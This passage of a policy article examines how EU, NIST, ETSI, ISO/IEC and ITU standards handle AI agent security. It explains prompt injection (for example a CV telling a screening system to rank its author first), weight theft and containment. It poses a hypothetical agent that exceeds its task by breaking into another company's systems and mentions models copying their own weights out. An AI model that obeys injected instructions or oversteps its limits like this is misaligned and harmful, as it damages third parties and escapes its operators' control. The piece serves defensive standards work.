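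The definitions in prEN 18282 also depend on the system having a known purpose. CEN-CENELEC defines prompt injection as an attempt to influence a system "contrary to its intended use". A CV that tells a screening system to "rank this candidate first" clearly fits this definition. But an AI office assistant is supposed to help with whatever arrives. The same email, "please send the signed contract to our accountant", could be a routine request or an attempted theft, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants.

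### Why filters do not stop prompt injection

Web developers prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's text separate from the database commands, but a language model allows no such separation. The developer's hidden instructions, the user's request and the text of an applicant's email all reach the model as one sequence of words and symbols. CEN-CENELEC uses one term, "inference data", for user inputs, system prompts and contextual information. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model more likely to ignore them, but an attacker can look for wording that it will still follow.

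Filtering the input works much better for a database than for a language model. Database commands have a short, known list of special characters, so a program can neutralise every one. Nobody can list all the ways to phrase an instruction in English, let alone in every language the model can process, and many harmless documents also contain instructions.

Suppose the recruitment agent reads 10,000 documents a month, 20 of which contain malicious instructions. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 19 attacks, miss one and hold up about 100 harmless documents. With the CV ranker, one missed attack might only distort a ranking, but with an agent that can send email, it may be enough to leak the applicant database.

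A standard can therefore do more by limiting what happens after an injection succeeds. It could require a person to approve any message that contains personal data, or require the provider to use one model to read outside documents and another, which never sees them, to act. Such limits make the agent less useful, since a recruiter who has to approve every reply saves little time. Tests should also count harmful actions, because an agent that writes a strange sentence does much less damage than one that emails the database to a stranger.

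prEN 18282 probably does not go into this much detail. Its clause on threats to generative models, including large language models, takes up about a page at most, compared with about two pages on data poisoning. None of the draft's headings mentions agents. A provider could still apply other parts of the draft to agents. For example, CEN-CENELEC's definition of a system's "configuration" includes its integration settings, so a careful provider could treat the list of tools an agent may use as an asset that needs protection.

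### The separate EU rules for the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping attackers. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with 200 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 8 trillion tokens.

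Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 15 is mainly meant to stop attackers from changing how a system behaves, while this Article 55 duty also has to cover theft, because someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

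The details are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that month. Signatories decide which attackers their security has to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. To protect unreleased model weights, they encrypt them, keep a record of every device that stores them, restrict who and what can access them, and have outside experts review the security. They can use other measures that achieve the same goals.

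A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its network, which gives its security team more time to notice a theft of model weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. A thief could copy that in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second.

CEN-CENELEC describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting an AI system's outputs, responses or interfaces. Breaking into a server and copying the weights file is a conventional attack, which the draft standard prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

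The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exception makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that the duty to protect a given model can lapse as open models improve.

The code also covers measures beyond security. According to the European Commission, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give any available reports to its AI Office. As an example of a safety measure, the code gives staged access, in which a developer first releases a model to a few users.

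The AI Act lets providers rely on the code of practice for their Article 55 duties until a harmonised standard exists, but it sets no date for that standard. The current European drafts are for high-risk systems. prEN 18282 supports only Article 15(5), so following it would not give a model provider a presumption of conformity with Article 55. The Commission would probably need to make a separate request for a standard covering these models.

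These rules leave a gap for agents. Article 55 requires the developer of a very large model to protect it, but an email assistant built on that model is usually not high-risk, so Article 15 does not require its provider to defend it against prompt injection. If the assistant is a software product, the Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of the gap.

### What the standards bodies have begun

NIST has started the most work on agents. In February 2026, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: to support industry-led standards, to encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and to fund research on agents' security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). One strand of the work, covered in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management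 Systems* (2026), deals with how an agent proves its identity and permissions.

In November, Vassilev and colleagues issued a draft of the next edition of their taxonomy of attacks. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). NIST also plans two control overlays, one for single agents and one for several agents that work together.

ETSI is mostly relying on its existing work. At its security conference in October, Scott Cadzow gave a talk titled *EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI* (2026). The remit of ETSI's AI security committee, described in ETSI's *TC SAI*, includes threats to AI systems from other AIs, and the committee has worked on a common format for reporting AI incidents.

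ISO/IEC does not appear to have started a security standard specifically for agents. Its new guidance on threats, ISO/IEC 27090, covers prompt injection, but the commentary *AI security standard 27090* points out that the project began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an ISO/IEC standard on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red-teaming.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, has gone further in writing new documents, including *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* and *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents*. Constantin (2026) reports in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that ITU also set up a group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control. In a letter of 30 July, *LS on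 the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), ITU invited two ISO/IEC committees to join.

| Body | Work on agents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Taxonomy of attacks | Draft; comments due by 18 December |
| NIST | Control overlays for agents | Proposed; the only outline so far is for predictive AI |
| NIST | Identity and authorisation | Comments on a concept paper closed in April; blog series under way |
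| ETSI | EN 304 223 as a baseline | Published, but not written specifically for agents |
| ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | Published, but not written specifically for agents |
| ITU | Security requirements for agents | Under study; due in March 2027 |
| ITU | Security framework for autonomous agents | Under study; due in late 2028 |

### Break-ins without an attacker

An agent could also break into a system without an attacker tampering with the model or giving it hidden instructions. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that the target network is a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet. The agent ignores signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into another company's systems.

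This case falls outside prEN 18282's idea of security because CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", and none are involved here. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident does not mention attackers, but it concerns harm to the AI system or its assets, and the agent broke into systems that belong to another company.

US agencies have a separate term for such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because the first term refers to the source of the trouble, the AI system, and the second to what was under threat, such as a computer network or its data.

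The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply here. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions resulting from prompt injection as instructed, so they would not treat a hijacked agent as primarily a control incident. The agent in the example was instructed to attack something, though not those systems. The case probably still qualifies as a control incident because the definition covers agents that exceed the intended scope of a task, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting it could argue otherwise.

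Robustness covers the misconfiguration, which is an accidental fault in the agent's environment. It fits the agent's behaviour less well, because a robust system normally keeps doing its job when conditions change, and this agent kept going when it should have stopped. A robustness test for agents would have to count stopping as a success in cases like this.

The third possibility is **safety**, through risk management. The European draft on risk management applies even when there is no attacker, so it could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. But it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that loses only a day's work to an intruding agent may not have suffered any of these harms.

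When an alarm goes off, the operator may not know whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has exceeded its limits on its own, but has to cut its network access in either case. Security standards should therefore cover containment whatever the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, sending their traffic through a monitored gateway, and using a strict list of permitted addresses where possible. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to check the containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

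The code of practice already takes a similar approach by treating a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the developer's network as a kind of insider threat. CEN-CENELEC would find it harder to do the same in prEN 18282, because Article 15(5) refers to third parties. Tests of whether an agent stays within its limits could go into the separate robustness standard, which JTC 21 can still change.

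### Extend the baselines or start again?

The main argument for extending existing standards is that many of the necessary measures are long established. An agent, like an employee, should have no more access than its task requires. ETSI's requirement to manage the risks of superfluous functions already covers a recruitment agent that can issue payments but doesn't need to. NIST, NSA and CISA link many of their practices to specific outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so a firm that uses the framework can see what to add. Extending a standard is also quicker than writing a new one. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, and a new document on agents that took as long could be out of date when published.

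Those who want new standards think the problem is much bigger. According to ITU, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs its security standards group, compares the scope of the work to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, a general plan from about 40 years ago for how computer networks should communicate. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) defines agents as software that acts for users, often by calling on other agents. Suppose a recruiter's agent asks a university's agent to confirm an applicant's degree. The university needs to know whom the agent represents, whether the applicant agreed, and whether that permission is still valid. Both organisations could follow EN 304 223 and still be unable to exchange this information if their systems record permissions differently.

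Engineers still use the OSI model to explain networks, but the internet mostly runs on simpler protocols that people were already using while committees worked on the OSI protocols. ITU's work on agent protocols could likewise go mostly unused if companies settle on a protocol before ITU finishes in 2028.

Rival standards are also a risk. Chinese companies and a Chinese ministry support ITU's draft security requirements, while NIST wants its initiative to help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". A European provider could have to support two incompatible ways of identifying an agent.

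Extending the baselines is better for measures an organisation can take alone, such as restricting an agent's tools, keeping logs and shutting the agent down. New standards make more sense for identity and permissions, where a measure works only if the other party uses it too.
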